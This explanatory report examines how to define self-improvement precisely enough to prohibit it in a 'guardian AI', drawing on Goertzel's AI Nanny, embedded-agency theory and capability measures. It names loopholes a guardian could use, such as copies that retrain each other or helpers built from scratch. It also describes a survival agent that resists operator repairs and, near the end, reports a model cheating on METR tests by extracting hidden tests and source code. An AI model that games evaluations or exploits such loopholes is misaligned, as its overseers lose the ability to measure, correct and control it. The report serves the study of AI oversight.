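# Defining self-improvement precisely enough to prohibit it in an AI system

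## Why a guardian AI would be forbidden to improve itself

In some proposals for a safe transition to advanced artificial intelligence, people build one AI system strong enough to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, give it that task and little else, and forbid it to make itself stronger. This report calls such a system a *guardian AI*. The proposals rely on that prohibition, which in its shortest form is "The system must not improve itself." This sentence, the *test clause*, is a first draft, which the report tests word by word and rewrites where it fails.

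A guardian AI would be forbidden to improve itself because its makers decide whether to trust it by examining the system as it is before they switch it on. If it later becomes far more capable, their findings may no longer apply, and by then it has power over every AI laboratory on Earth. Self-improvement could also start runaway growth in machine capability, which is one of the things a guardian exists to prevent.

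### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an early version in some detail in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011). He imagined a machine with general intelligence somewhat above the human level, connected to worldwide surveillance and in command of a large force of robots. "Somewhat above" is a loose measure, since Goertzel compares the gap to the one between humans and apes. The machine would hold back the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly outgrows that of its makers, while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. Within 200 years it would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. In a journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), the intelligence is "mildly superhuman" and the delay may be permanent.

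The nanny's programmed goals include two restraints on the nanny itself, a strong inhibition against changing those goals and "a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its general intelligence". They also include ending disease and scarcity, so the nanny's job is wider than a guardian's.

Goertzel argues from five premises: nobody can halt technological progress; as it continues, destruction takes less money and less skill; people lose the ability to monitor it; a permanent halt would be undesirable anyway; and a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably launch a good Singularity. The last premise depends on the restraint on self-improvement. Goertzel was comparing the nanny with "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a system that keeps human-friendly goals while it rewrites itself to massively superhuman intelligence. Goertzel wrote that nobody knows how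 to make goals survive that much rewriting, whereas a nanny is "merely" a very difficult piece of science and engineering. Goertzel is willing to accept that the nanny can't make itself dramatically more intelligent during the 200 years.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that banning self-improvement would really save work. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963, reports their suggestion that a safe nanny would need solutions to most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. The objection seems right about one large part of the work, choosing the right goals for a machine that is superhuman from the start. A ban removes the problem of keeping goals fixed through self-improvement, but it doesn't help with that choice. Goertzel concedes that this is a tough problem without a perfect solution. He proposes giving the nanny a further goal, openness to people who suggest that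 it has misread its instructions, but admits that it could misread that goal too.

The restraint on self-improvement is itself one of the instructions open to misreading, and it already exists in three versions that restrict different things. The list of goals restrains *rapid* change in *general intelligence*. Later in the same essay, the nanny's programming forbids it to "radically modify itself", which restricts the size of a change to any part of the system. TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963 describe a nanny reluctant to increase its intelligence at any speed. The first version permits slow growth, which can still be large over two centuries. A quantity that rises by one per cent a year is about seven times as large after 200 years.

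Goertzel's design also gives the nanny a reason to improve itself. Goertzel says it would recognise a technology smarter than itself by watching over people as an intelligent person might watch over a room full of chimpanzees. That comparison holds only while the nanny stays much smarter than everyone else. Keeping that lead is one of its goals, and it could do so by holding others back or by making itself smarter. If a rival got past its defences, holding others back would have failed, and the inhibition would then block the most obvious remedy, which is for the nanny to improve itself.

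### The known-algorithm agent

*Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a related design with a different motive. In this design, the first decisively powerful AI consists of algorithms that people understand, and it does not modify itself extensively. Its strength might come from running known methods on a very large cluster of computers, with people continuously monitoring its processes and the problems it is trying to solve.

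The hope is that forbidding self-improvement makes several safety problems "much simpler". One is reflective stability, which is whether a system that can reconsider its own design will keep its goals and ways of reasoning. Another is ontology identification, which is finding the parts of the system's internal picture of the world that correspond to what its makers care about. A third is limiting dangerous capabilities. Overseers who know how the algorithm represents things have some chance of following what it is doing, but they would lose that chance if the system replaced its own workings with something unfamiliar.

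Goertzel wants to limit how intelligent the machine becomes, while the Arbital design is meant to keep it understandable to people, so a change can be acceptable under one aim and not the other. If the operators triple the number of computers running a familiar algorithm, the system may become much more capable, but people understand it as well as before, and Arbital's description expressly allows this kind of strength. If the system instead rewrites its code into a form nobody can read, without changing its performance, it stays within Goertzel's limit on intelligence but defeats the purpose of the Arbital design.

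Arbital acknowledges that nobody knows how much builders would give up by forgoing self-modification, so nobody knows whether such an agent could be the first to reach a decisive level of capability. It is also not enough for the builders to intend the restriction. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they did not always like how their brains handled arithmetic, so they built calculators from materials around them. An agent that would prefer to think differently might behave similarly. Constant supervision might detect most such cases but still miss some.

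A commenter on the same page doubts that self-modification is a distinct category. The commenter argues that AI researchers already work with powerful computational tools, that those tools will get stronger until human involvement stops helping, and that an AI redesigning itself is just an AI doing AI design. The reply on the page draws the line at human understanding. A neural network in training can be described as "improving itself", but ordinary training does not change the algorithm so much that people no longer know what is going on. This line is usable for builders who want to keep understanding their systems, but it leaves out a great deal as a definition of self-improvement, because a system could improve enormously by well-understood means without crossing it.

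### Modification, improvement and recursion

*Self-modification* is any change a system makes to its own code, memory or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), whether or not the system becomes more capable. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their code to escape detection but work no better afterwards. *Self-improvement* is an increase in a system's capability that the system itself causes. The gains often run out quickly. A program that speeds up other programs can be run on its own code, and Yampolskiy imagines a gain of perhaps 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second and soon nothing. In *recursive self-improvement*, each gain helps to produce the next, so the system, in Yampolskiy's phrase, "gets better at getting better".

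The idea of recursive improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The machine he described builds other machines and does not have to modify itself.

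In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) placed the process within a single system, a *seed AI* designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky contrasts this with human culture, where knowledge has accumulated at an accelerating pace while the brains that produce it have stayed much the same. A seed AI would improve its own ability to make improvements as well as whatever it works on.

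*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest version, a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. A rewrite is useful if it yields higher utility, typically the sum of expected future rewards, than leaving the code unchanged. This definition is exact only if the designers supply a utility function in advance, and the machine cannot make any real improvement that it cannot prove useful.

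### What the word covers today

Current AI systems have several parts that can change separately. The central part is a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of *weights*. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and developers commonly freeze them once the model is in use. The *scaffold*, or harness, is ordinary software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and a memory, and calls it repeatedly until a task is finished. *Inference compute* is the computing power used to run the trained model. With more of it, a system can write several drafts, compare them and search for a better answer.

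Capability can therefore rise while the weights stay the same. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, cite earlier work in which extra computing power used for revision and search improved results more than a larger model did. They survey 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and begin by observing that the term "self-improvement" covers several different things. They sort the technical papers into four categories and put the remaining 60, on theory, limits and safety, in a fifth.

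| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| The system's behaviour while in use | A model rereads its draft and corrects an error; an agent rewrites its own scaffold | 393 |
| The model, through further training | A model trains on data that it generated | 340 |
| The evaluator that defines "better" | A system strengthens the judge that scores its answers | 318 |
| AI research itself | A system proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and discovers algorithms | 139 |

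The range of meanings is more useful than the counts, which are weak evidence because a single annotator classified a sample that favours recent work. Researchers have used "self-improvement" both for correcting a draft, which is gone when the task ends, and for changing a scaffold, where changes accumulate indefinitely. Chen and colleagues define the term to include any system that helps produce a better version of itself *or of its own outputs*. Under that definition, a guardian would break the test clause whenever it fixed a mistake in a report.

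*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It classes nearly all current language models and agents as self-improving in the weak, non-recursive sense, because they rely on machine learning to get better at their tasks. By that standard, a guardian built from such a model would already count as self-improving when it started work.

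### Four demands and three kinds of clause

A definition fit for a guardian has to meet four demands:

1. It must cover every route to greater capability.
2. It must leave the guardian able to do its job.
3. It must let an overseer tell whether the guardian has broken it.
4. It must hold when the guardian looks for gaps.

A narrow technical definition covers too little. Yampolskiy notes that more memory or a faster processor will improve almost any system, but that this is not *recursive* self-improvement, because the system has not become better at improving itself. A guardian forbidden only the recursive kind could therefore keep buying computers. A rule that binds only the guardian also fails to cover any helper agents it creates, a gap discussed below as the subagent loophole. A wide definition fails the second demand, because a guardian that may not learn from what it sees or correct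 its own errors will sooner or later lose track of the projects it is supposed to stop.

Chen and colleagues found no methods in the technical literature for showing that a training loop is not self-improving past a threshold, and they call this the most underpopulated research niche in their survey.

The last demand follows from the guardian's job. A guardian has to outwit people who are trying to hide dangerous projects, so it will be a *capable optimizer*, meaning a system that searches widely and well for ways to reach its goal, including ways its makers did not foresee. Such a system can keep its goals unchanged and still find that becoming more capable would help it achieve them. Goertzel sees no reason why an AI built to pursue certain goals should be inclined to change them. He may be right, but that would not stop the AI from trying to increase its capability.

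Drafters, including those writing current AI bills, can attach a prohibition to an act, a result or a purpose. An *act-based* clause forbids listed acts: "The system must not alter its own weights or scaffold." A *result-based* clause forbids a measured outcome: "The system's score on a fixed set of tests must not rise above its score on the day it was switched on." This example is a *cap*, a rule that the guardian's capability may not rise above a set level. A *purpose-based* clause forbids acts done for a certain reason: "The system must not do anything in order to become more capable." Goertzel's inhibition is closest to a result-based clause with a speed limit, and Arbital's description is mainly act-based. The test clause could be act-based or result-based, because "improve" can mean to work on a thing or to succeed in making it better.

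The choice of clause matters even in routine cases. Suppose a guardian rents extra computers to clear a backlog of surveillance footage, and the added computing power also raises its test scores. The guardian has broken the result-based clause but not the act-based one, because it changed neither its weights nor its scaffold. Whether it has broken the purpose-based clause depends on why it rented the computers, which an overseer would have to find out. Before applying any of the three clauses, the overseer would also need to know whether the rented computers are now part of "the system".

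## Which parts and copies count as the system itself

Whether the rented computers have become part of "the system" depends on what "itself", the last word of the test clause, covers. The word refers back to "the system", and a modern AI system has no single boundary. Hundreds of processes may use one file of weights at once, each with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done so far. The developer may also keep older versions and be training a newer one. The clause refers to the system both as the thing that must not do the improving and as the thing that must not be improved, and these two need not have the same boundary.

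### Six places to draw the line

The table lists six candidates, roughly from narrow to wide.

| What "the system" could mean | A change this covers | A change this misses |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The guardian retrains its model on its own case files | The guardian rewrites the scaffold so that the model checks its work |
| One running instance | The instance reorganises its notes so that it can work faster | The instance retrains the stored weights that the next instance will load |
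| The model with its scaffold | The guardian rewrites its scaffold | The guardian starts a thousand copies |
| All running copies | The guardian starts a thousand copies | The guardian trains a better version that nobody has switched on yet |
| The line of versions | The guardian trains a better version to take its place | The guardian pays a laboratory for a separate, stronger system that it can consult |
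| The organisation that runs it | The guardian helps its operators design faster chips for their own data centre | The guardian gives the same help to an outside chip maker, which sells the chips to everyone |

The weights are a convenient boundary because an overseer can record a digital fingerprint of the file on the first day and compare it later. But capability can rise while the weights stay fixed, so the guardian could improve a great deal and still match its fingerprint at every check.

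A running instance may last only as long as one task. If it retrains the stored weights, it gains nothing, because it is still running on the weights it loaded at the start. Instances that start later get the benefit. The stored weights could therefore improve with each instance even though no instance had improved itself.

The model with its scaffold is closer to what people usually mean by an AI agent, but the definition must also specify which copies count. Suppose copy A retrains copy B to be more capable, and B then does the same for A. If "the system" means one installation, neither copy has improved itself. Counting all running copies as one system would cover this case, but not a version that is still in training.

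The line of versions needs a rule for deciding which later versions belong to it. Suppose the operators replace the scaffold in March and the weights in June. By July none of the original parts are left, but the staff would still call the system the guardian, because the new parts took over the work of the old ones. That seems right for a safety rule, because otherwise the prohibition would lapse at the first full upgrade.

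Defining the system as the whole organisation is too broad. The operators' own engineers would then be part of the system, so every upgrade they installed would count as self-improvement, and the clause would prohibit them from repairing their own machine.

### An agent made of the same material as its surroundings

Much of the theory of rational agents avoids this problem by placing the agent outside the world it acts on. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist". Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is fixed, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it. It is therefore clear what counts as part of such an agent, and the agent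 cannot modify itself.

Real agents are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this by contrasting two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat himself as unchanging and indivisible. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

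Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts. If those parts resemble its surroundings, the agent also has no natural boundary. So the systems that could break the test clause are the same ones for which "itself" is hard to define.

Copies add a further difficulty, because an environment much larger than the agent may contain other instances of it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and say that whether one should act as if its decisions control both depends on how you draw the boundary around "yourself". Whether copy A and copy B improved themselves when they retrained each other depends on the same boundary. If it surrounds one copy, each improved a different system, but if it surrounds the program they share, a single decision by that program improved it in two places.

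AIXI cannot handle a second copy of itself because it models only environments that are computable in a certain technical sense, and AIXI isn't computable in that sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a world containing another AIXI is therefore outside the set of environments the first one models, so the usual guarantees about the first one's behaviour no longer apply.

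### Models in which the agent's program can change

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made the agent part of its environment in stages. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) describes an agent that can modify its own code and an environment that can read that code but not alter it. In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau), the environment can also alter the code. The agent proposes its next program as part of each action, and the environment returns the program that will run.

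One agent in the companion paper comes close to obeying a strict version of the test clause. This "survival agent" receives a utility of 1 at each step if its current code is identical to its original code, and 0 otherwise. It has no incentive to improve itself, but Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments it stops exploring. Once it assigns a high enough probability to a certain action getting its code deleted, it never tries that action again, even if the danger has passed. It also has a reason to stop anyone else from changing its code, which for a guardian would include operators who want to install a repair. A clause that defines "itself" as the exact original code should therefore restrict what the guardian does without giving it the goal of preserving that code.

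Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, went further by letting the environment carry out the agent's computation. Their final equation describes the agent's whole life as a sequence of policies, π₁, π₂ and so on, without separate symbols for actions and observations. One term gives the probability that the environment will produce a particular next policy from the history of earlier ones, and a utility function scores each history, weighted by time step. The programmers choose π₁, which must fit within a set number of bits. Later policies have no such limit, and the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear".

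Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells. As the rules run, the pattern that mattered may drift out of the square, or its effects may spread over the whole grid. Later policies are then best understood as a view of whatever part of the environment the designers have decided to score. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" and "What is an agent?" among the questions their framework lets people discuss, but they leave both open. This matters for drafting a prohibition because the makers can say exactly what the agent is when they have just written it, but later somebody has to decide what counts as the agent.

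Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, separated self-modification from other actions much more precisely. In their first model, every action has two parts, aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁), where ǎₜ affects the world and πₜ₊₁ selects the policy the agent will use at the next step. An agent that always selects its current policy (πₜ₊₁ = πₜ) is "non-modifying". In their second model, the agent selects its next utility function instead, which changes its later behaviour indirectly.

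The condition πₜ₊₁ = πₜ is probably the most exact version of "must not modify itself" that anyone has written down, but it permits more than that phrase suggests. A policy in this model is a function from the agent's whole history to its next action. A standard learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which updates its estimates of how much reward each action will bring, follows one such function throughout, even though it behaves differently after a thousand games than after ten. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not count this kind of learning as self-modification. A guardian could learn every day for ten years without modifying itself in this sense, and it could also order more computers, since that belongs to ǎₜ.

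The two parts of an action may be hard to separate in a real machine. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its designers believed that it could only type moves, but a bug in the interface lets it type a command that resets its own utility function. In another example, a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, which also changes its future policy even though the rover only moved its wheels.

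### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued about a similar boundary in people. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Under their parity principle, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it works in a way that we would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers take their first case from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would accept the implant as part of the player's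 thinking, and it performs the same computation as the button.

The better-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address in it and walks there. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, and that he believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up. They accept that an outside resource must be reliably available when needed, so a calculator borrowed once wouldn't qualify.

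Many AI agents keep a file in their scaffold that is very like Otto's notebook. They record what they learn in it and read it before each task. Clark later gave three rough conditions for counting such a resource as part of the mind: it is reliably available and typically used, its user trusts its contents more or less automatically, and those contents are easy to retrieve. A guardian's memory file could meet all three. A public search engine would probably not meet the trust condition, at least if the guardian checks what it finds there.

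Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, argue that the extended mind view rests on what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of treating one thing as part of another because the two are closely connected. For example, the nerve cells that lead to a muscle control its contraction, but they are not part of the muscle. To decide whether a notebook belongs to a mind, Adams and Aizawa argue, we need a theory of what makes any process cognitive, and they think the evidence points to a kind of processing that happens in brains and not in tools. The dispute is still open, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against this objection.

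A prohibition doesn't need to settle whether a component is part of the system's mind. A guardian with a better memory file does its job better whether or not the file is part of its mind, and the gain in capability is what matters for safety. The parity principle is a good guide here because it is about what a component contributes rather than where it is. But Adams and Aizawa's objection still applies in another form. The guardian also depends on the electricity grid, the internet and its human staff, and it would perform worse if it lost any of them. If everything it depends on counted as part of the system, the system would include much of the economy. Drafters therefore have to name the parts instead of relying on a general principle about connection to set the boundary.

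### Improvement that happens in no particular agent

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions whether there is a single thing whose improvement matters, which is an assumption behind even a complete list of parts. It describes many separate AI services that each do some of the work of AI research and development, so the technology as a whole improves although no service works on itself.

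Recent writing on recursive improvement has moved in the same direction. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, explain in a footnote that they mean the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" in a "purely structural way". The process feeds back into itself, and nothing follows about who or what is doing it. They distinguish three mechanisms:

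- **Better designs.** AI systems write better code, training methods or chip designs for the next generation of AI systems.
- **Better data.** AI systems produce proofs, tools, notes and other outputs that save effort later, for the same agent or for others. Developers can also train the next model on them. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman play in this way while its basic design stayed the same.
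- **Better organisation.** Agents specialise, the group gets more done with the same resources, and it spends the surplus on growing and specialising further.

In the third mechanism, a group of AI agents could become more capable while every member kept the same weights and scaffold. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this will matter. They note that today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel and much less from real specialisation.

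Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, and doesn't require one AI that rewrites itself. They also caution that more AI involvement in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop of improvement, and that improving one component may leave the whole arrangement no better at research.

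A rule addressed to one system has limited control over a process like this. If the guardian takes no part in the loop, the wording of its own prohibition doesn't matter, and the loop is the sort of thing it exists to watch. The case is harder when the guardian's ordinary work feeds the loop. Suppose it writes careful reports on the projects it has stopped, its operators' engineers train the next version on those reports, and a separate AI system grades the result. The next guardian is more capable partly because of those reports, though filing them was the present guardian's only part in the process.

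If the drafters added the words "or help to improve", the rule would cover the reports but would also make good record-keeping a violation. It seems better to leave those words out and write a separate rule for the people who run the loop, since they decide what to train and when to install it.

### New instructions, an exact copy and a smaller model

The first test case is the same model with new instructions. Because the instructions are part of the scaffold, the system has changed if it includes the scaffold, but not if it is only the weights. Including the scaffold is more useful, because instructions to plan before acting and to check results can make a model noticeably better at a task, and a model that reads them at the start of every job relies on them at least as steadily as Otto relies on his notebook. It also matters who wrote the instructions, since they may be self-improvement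 if the guardian did but are maintenance if its operators did.

The word "weights" can mean a particular file on a particular disk, or the numbers in that file, which an exact copy on another machine shares. If the clause covers only the file, the guardian can copy the file, improve the copy and leave the original untouched. If the clause covers the numbers, it applies to an exact copy from the moment the copy exists. But retraining the copy changes its numbers, and the guardian could then claim that the retrained copy is a different system. The clause therefore has to cover both copies and any later versions made from them.

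The third case is a smaller model that someone trains to imitate the guardian's outputs, a common technique called distillation. The smaller model has its own weights. It is neither a running instance of the guardian nor a copy, and it belongs to the line of versions only if descent can pass through outputs as well as weights. The second mechanism that Genewein and colleagues describe is a reason to say that it can. But under that rule, if the guardian's reports were public and a university trained a small model on them, that model would oddly become part of the guardian, even if nobody told the guardian or its operators. A test based on the model's job gives a more sensible answer. The smaller model is the next version if someone trains it to take over the guardian's work, and a separate system if it works alongside the guardian or for somebody else.

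The rewording below starts from the parts that the makers can identify with certainty on the first day, and it uses the same boundary for the thing that acts and the thing that must not get better:

> No part of the guardian may improve any part of the guardian. "The guardian" means the weights and the scaffold, including the scaffold's instructions and stored memory, that the makers list on the day they switch it on. It also includes every copy of these, wherever the copy runs and however it later changes, and every version built to replace them.

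Under this wording, two copies that retrain each other both break the rule. Engineers who install new weights do not break it, but the rule also covers the new weights. Because of the phrase "built to replace them", an overseer would have to find out what a new model is for. The definition excludes the rented computers unless the makers add hardware to their list. It also excludes a helper that the guardian creates from scratch with no plan for it to take over, and creating such a helper is the simplest way around the clause.

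## What counts as an improvement

The wording so far forbids any part of the guardian from improving any part of the guardian, but it does not define "improve". To apply the prohibition, an overseer has to compare the guardian before and after a change and decide whether it became more capable. That requires a measure of capability and a rule for interpreting the result.

### Bug fixes and thinking time

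A clause against self-modification would forbid some harmless repairs and permit some gains in capability. Suppose the guardian notices that its scaffold puts the wrong date on its log files, and it corrects the faulty line. The clause would forbid this because the guardian has modified itself, even though it works exactly as well as before. If the operators instead let the guardian spend ten minutes on each case rather than one, it would check more of its reasoning and get more cases right. The clause would permit this because nobody has changed the weights or the scaffold.

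Some repairs raise a score. If a bug made the guardian skip every tenth photograph, fixing it might raise the guardian's detection score from 80 to 84. It seems safer to count this repair as an improvement and leave it to the operators, who can make it without breaking the clause. Even if the repair only restores the system the makers meant to build, the system they examined and decided to trust was the one that scored 80.

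Extra thinking time is harder to classify, because speed is not obviously a kind of ability. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) imagined a human-level AI whose software stays the same while ten years of hardware progress make it 1,000 times as fast. It could read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Hall tries to keep speed separate from the ability to learn, but admits that it is hard not to consider such a mind strictly more powerful than a human one. The separation matters even less for a guardian, because it has to find a dangerous project before the project succeeds.

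In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines a system's *grasp* of a task as the levels of performance it can reach with different amounts of computation, given a fixed amount of outside information. Extra thinking time lets the system use more computation without changing its grasp, whereas training can change the grasp itself. One chess program may play better than another with little computation but worse with a lot. An overseer who tests the guardian only on quick answers could therefore miss an improvement that appears when the guardian works on a problem for a week.

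### The Legg–Hutter measure

The best-known attempt to put all of a system's abilities into one number comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

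- π is the agent, described as a rule that gives its next action for any history of what it has done and observed.
- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
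- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in a 3-bit environment adds 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1 to its score, while an expected reward of 0.5 in a 10-bit environment adds only about 0.0005. Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess extremely well and did nothing else. Deep Blue scores very low, below even a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

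Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Some candidate programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones will stop. Legg and Hutter say they have given a definition and not a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test and describe the task as "not straightforward". An inspector who had to certify that a guardian's Υ was below a legal limit could only estimate it.

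The estimate would also depend on choices that the guardian's makers could dispute. Changing the reference computer changes the weights, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the reference computers are simple. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decision making across many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

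Even an exact value of Υ would make a poor threshold for a guardian. Suppose the shortest description of some dangerous task, such as breaking into a laboratory's computers, takes 1,000 bits. Going from complete failure to perfect success at that task would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to Υ. Υ also covers an agent's whole lifetime, including everything it will learn, so a guardian that followed the same learning rule for ten years would have the same Υ throughout.

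Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by running an agent in a random sample of environments. They also warn against defining a concept by whatever tests are available, because someone could build a number sequence that has a regular pattern but passes every test for randomness on a fixed list. The warning applies to a guardian too, but a rule that inspectors can enforce needs an agreed set of tests. The drafters have to choose the tests and decide how to combine the scores.

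### When one skill rises and another falls

A guardian's makers might test it on two skills, detecting hidden projects and planning how to stop them. The guardian might change its scaffold to spend less effort on searching and more on planning.

| | Detection | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, three to one for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| After | 70 | 60 | 65 | 67.5 |

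If planning and detection count equally, the guardian has improved by 5 points and broken the clause. If detection counts three times as much as planning, the guardian has got worse by 2.5 points and complied. If detection counts twice as much, the average doesn't change. The guardian is the same in all three cases, so whoever chooses the weights decides whether it has improved itself.

The averages also assume that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on both tests. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A thermometer does, because each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. With a different mix of tasks on the planning test, the same change might have produced a gain of 5 points instead of 20. The equal-weight average would then have fallen from 60 to 57.5.

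Current models have uneven skills of this kind. A November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to gain quickly on tasks whose results a computer can check. The models showed weaker judgement. They designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A combined score for research ability would therefore depend heavily on how many tasks of each kind it included.

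One response is to avoid averages and count a system as improved only if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. This is close to Sunehag's notion of dominance, under which two systems are incomparable if each is better than the other at some task. A ban based on this definition would be nearly useless, because the guardian could become far better at planning and still comply by getting slightly worse at chess.

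A better remedy is a separate ceiling for each skill. If the ceilings are 80 for detection and 40 for planning, a planning score of 60 breaks the rule regardless of the detection score. Nobody has to choose weights; people only have to agree on which results are better or worse on each test. The makers can also set a low ceiling for a dangerous skill and a higher one for a skill the job requires.

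With a ceiling on each listed skill, the guardian may no longer trade one skill for another, even when the exchange would make it safer or more useful. If smugglers change how they hide computer chips, for example, it may need better planning and be able to manage with less skill at detection, but the rule forbids that trade. Skills that the makers forgot to list have no ceiling. Long lists also produce false alarms. If there are 20 skills, each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a rise, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent. A margin above each ceiling reduces these alarms but also permits some real improvement.

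### How a scoring rule moves a measured capability

METR had to choose a scoring rule when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. METR reports capability as a *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50 per cent success. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

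METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same kind of scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on what the testers do with such attempts:

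| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Under a 24-hour cap, Sol would comply by METR's standard method but exceed the cap by the other two, even though the weights and recorded attempts are the same. A result-based clause that specifies a test and a number is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how to score every kind of attempt.

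METR's standard method suits measuring how well a model does honest software work, but a cap on a guardian is meant to limit what the system could do. Finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill that could also be used against other computers. Still, counting each exploit as 270 hours' worth of programming ability would be misleading. A separate ceiling for getting round restrictions would account for this skill without distorting the programming score.

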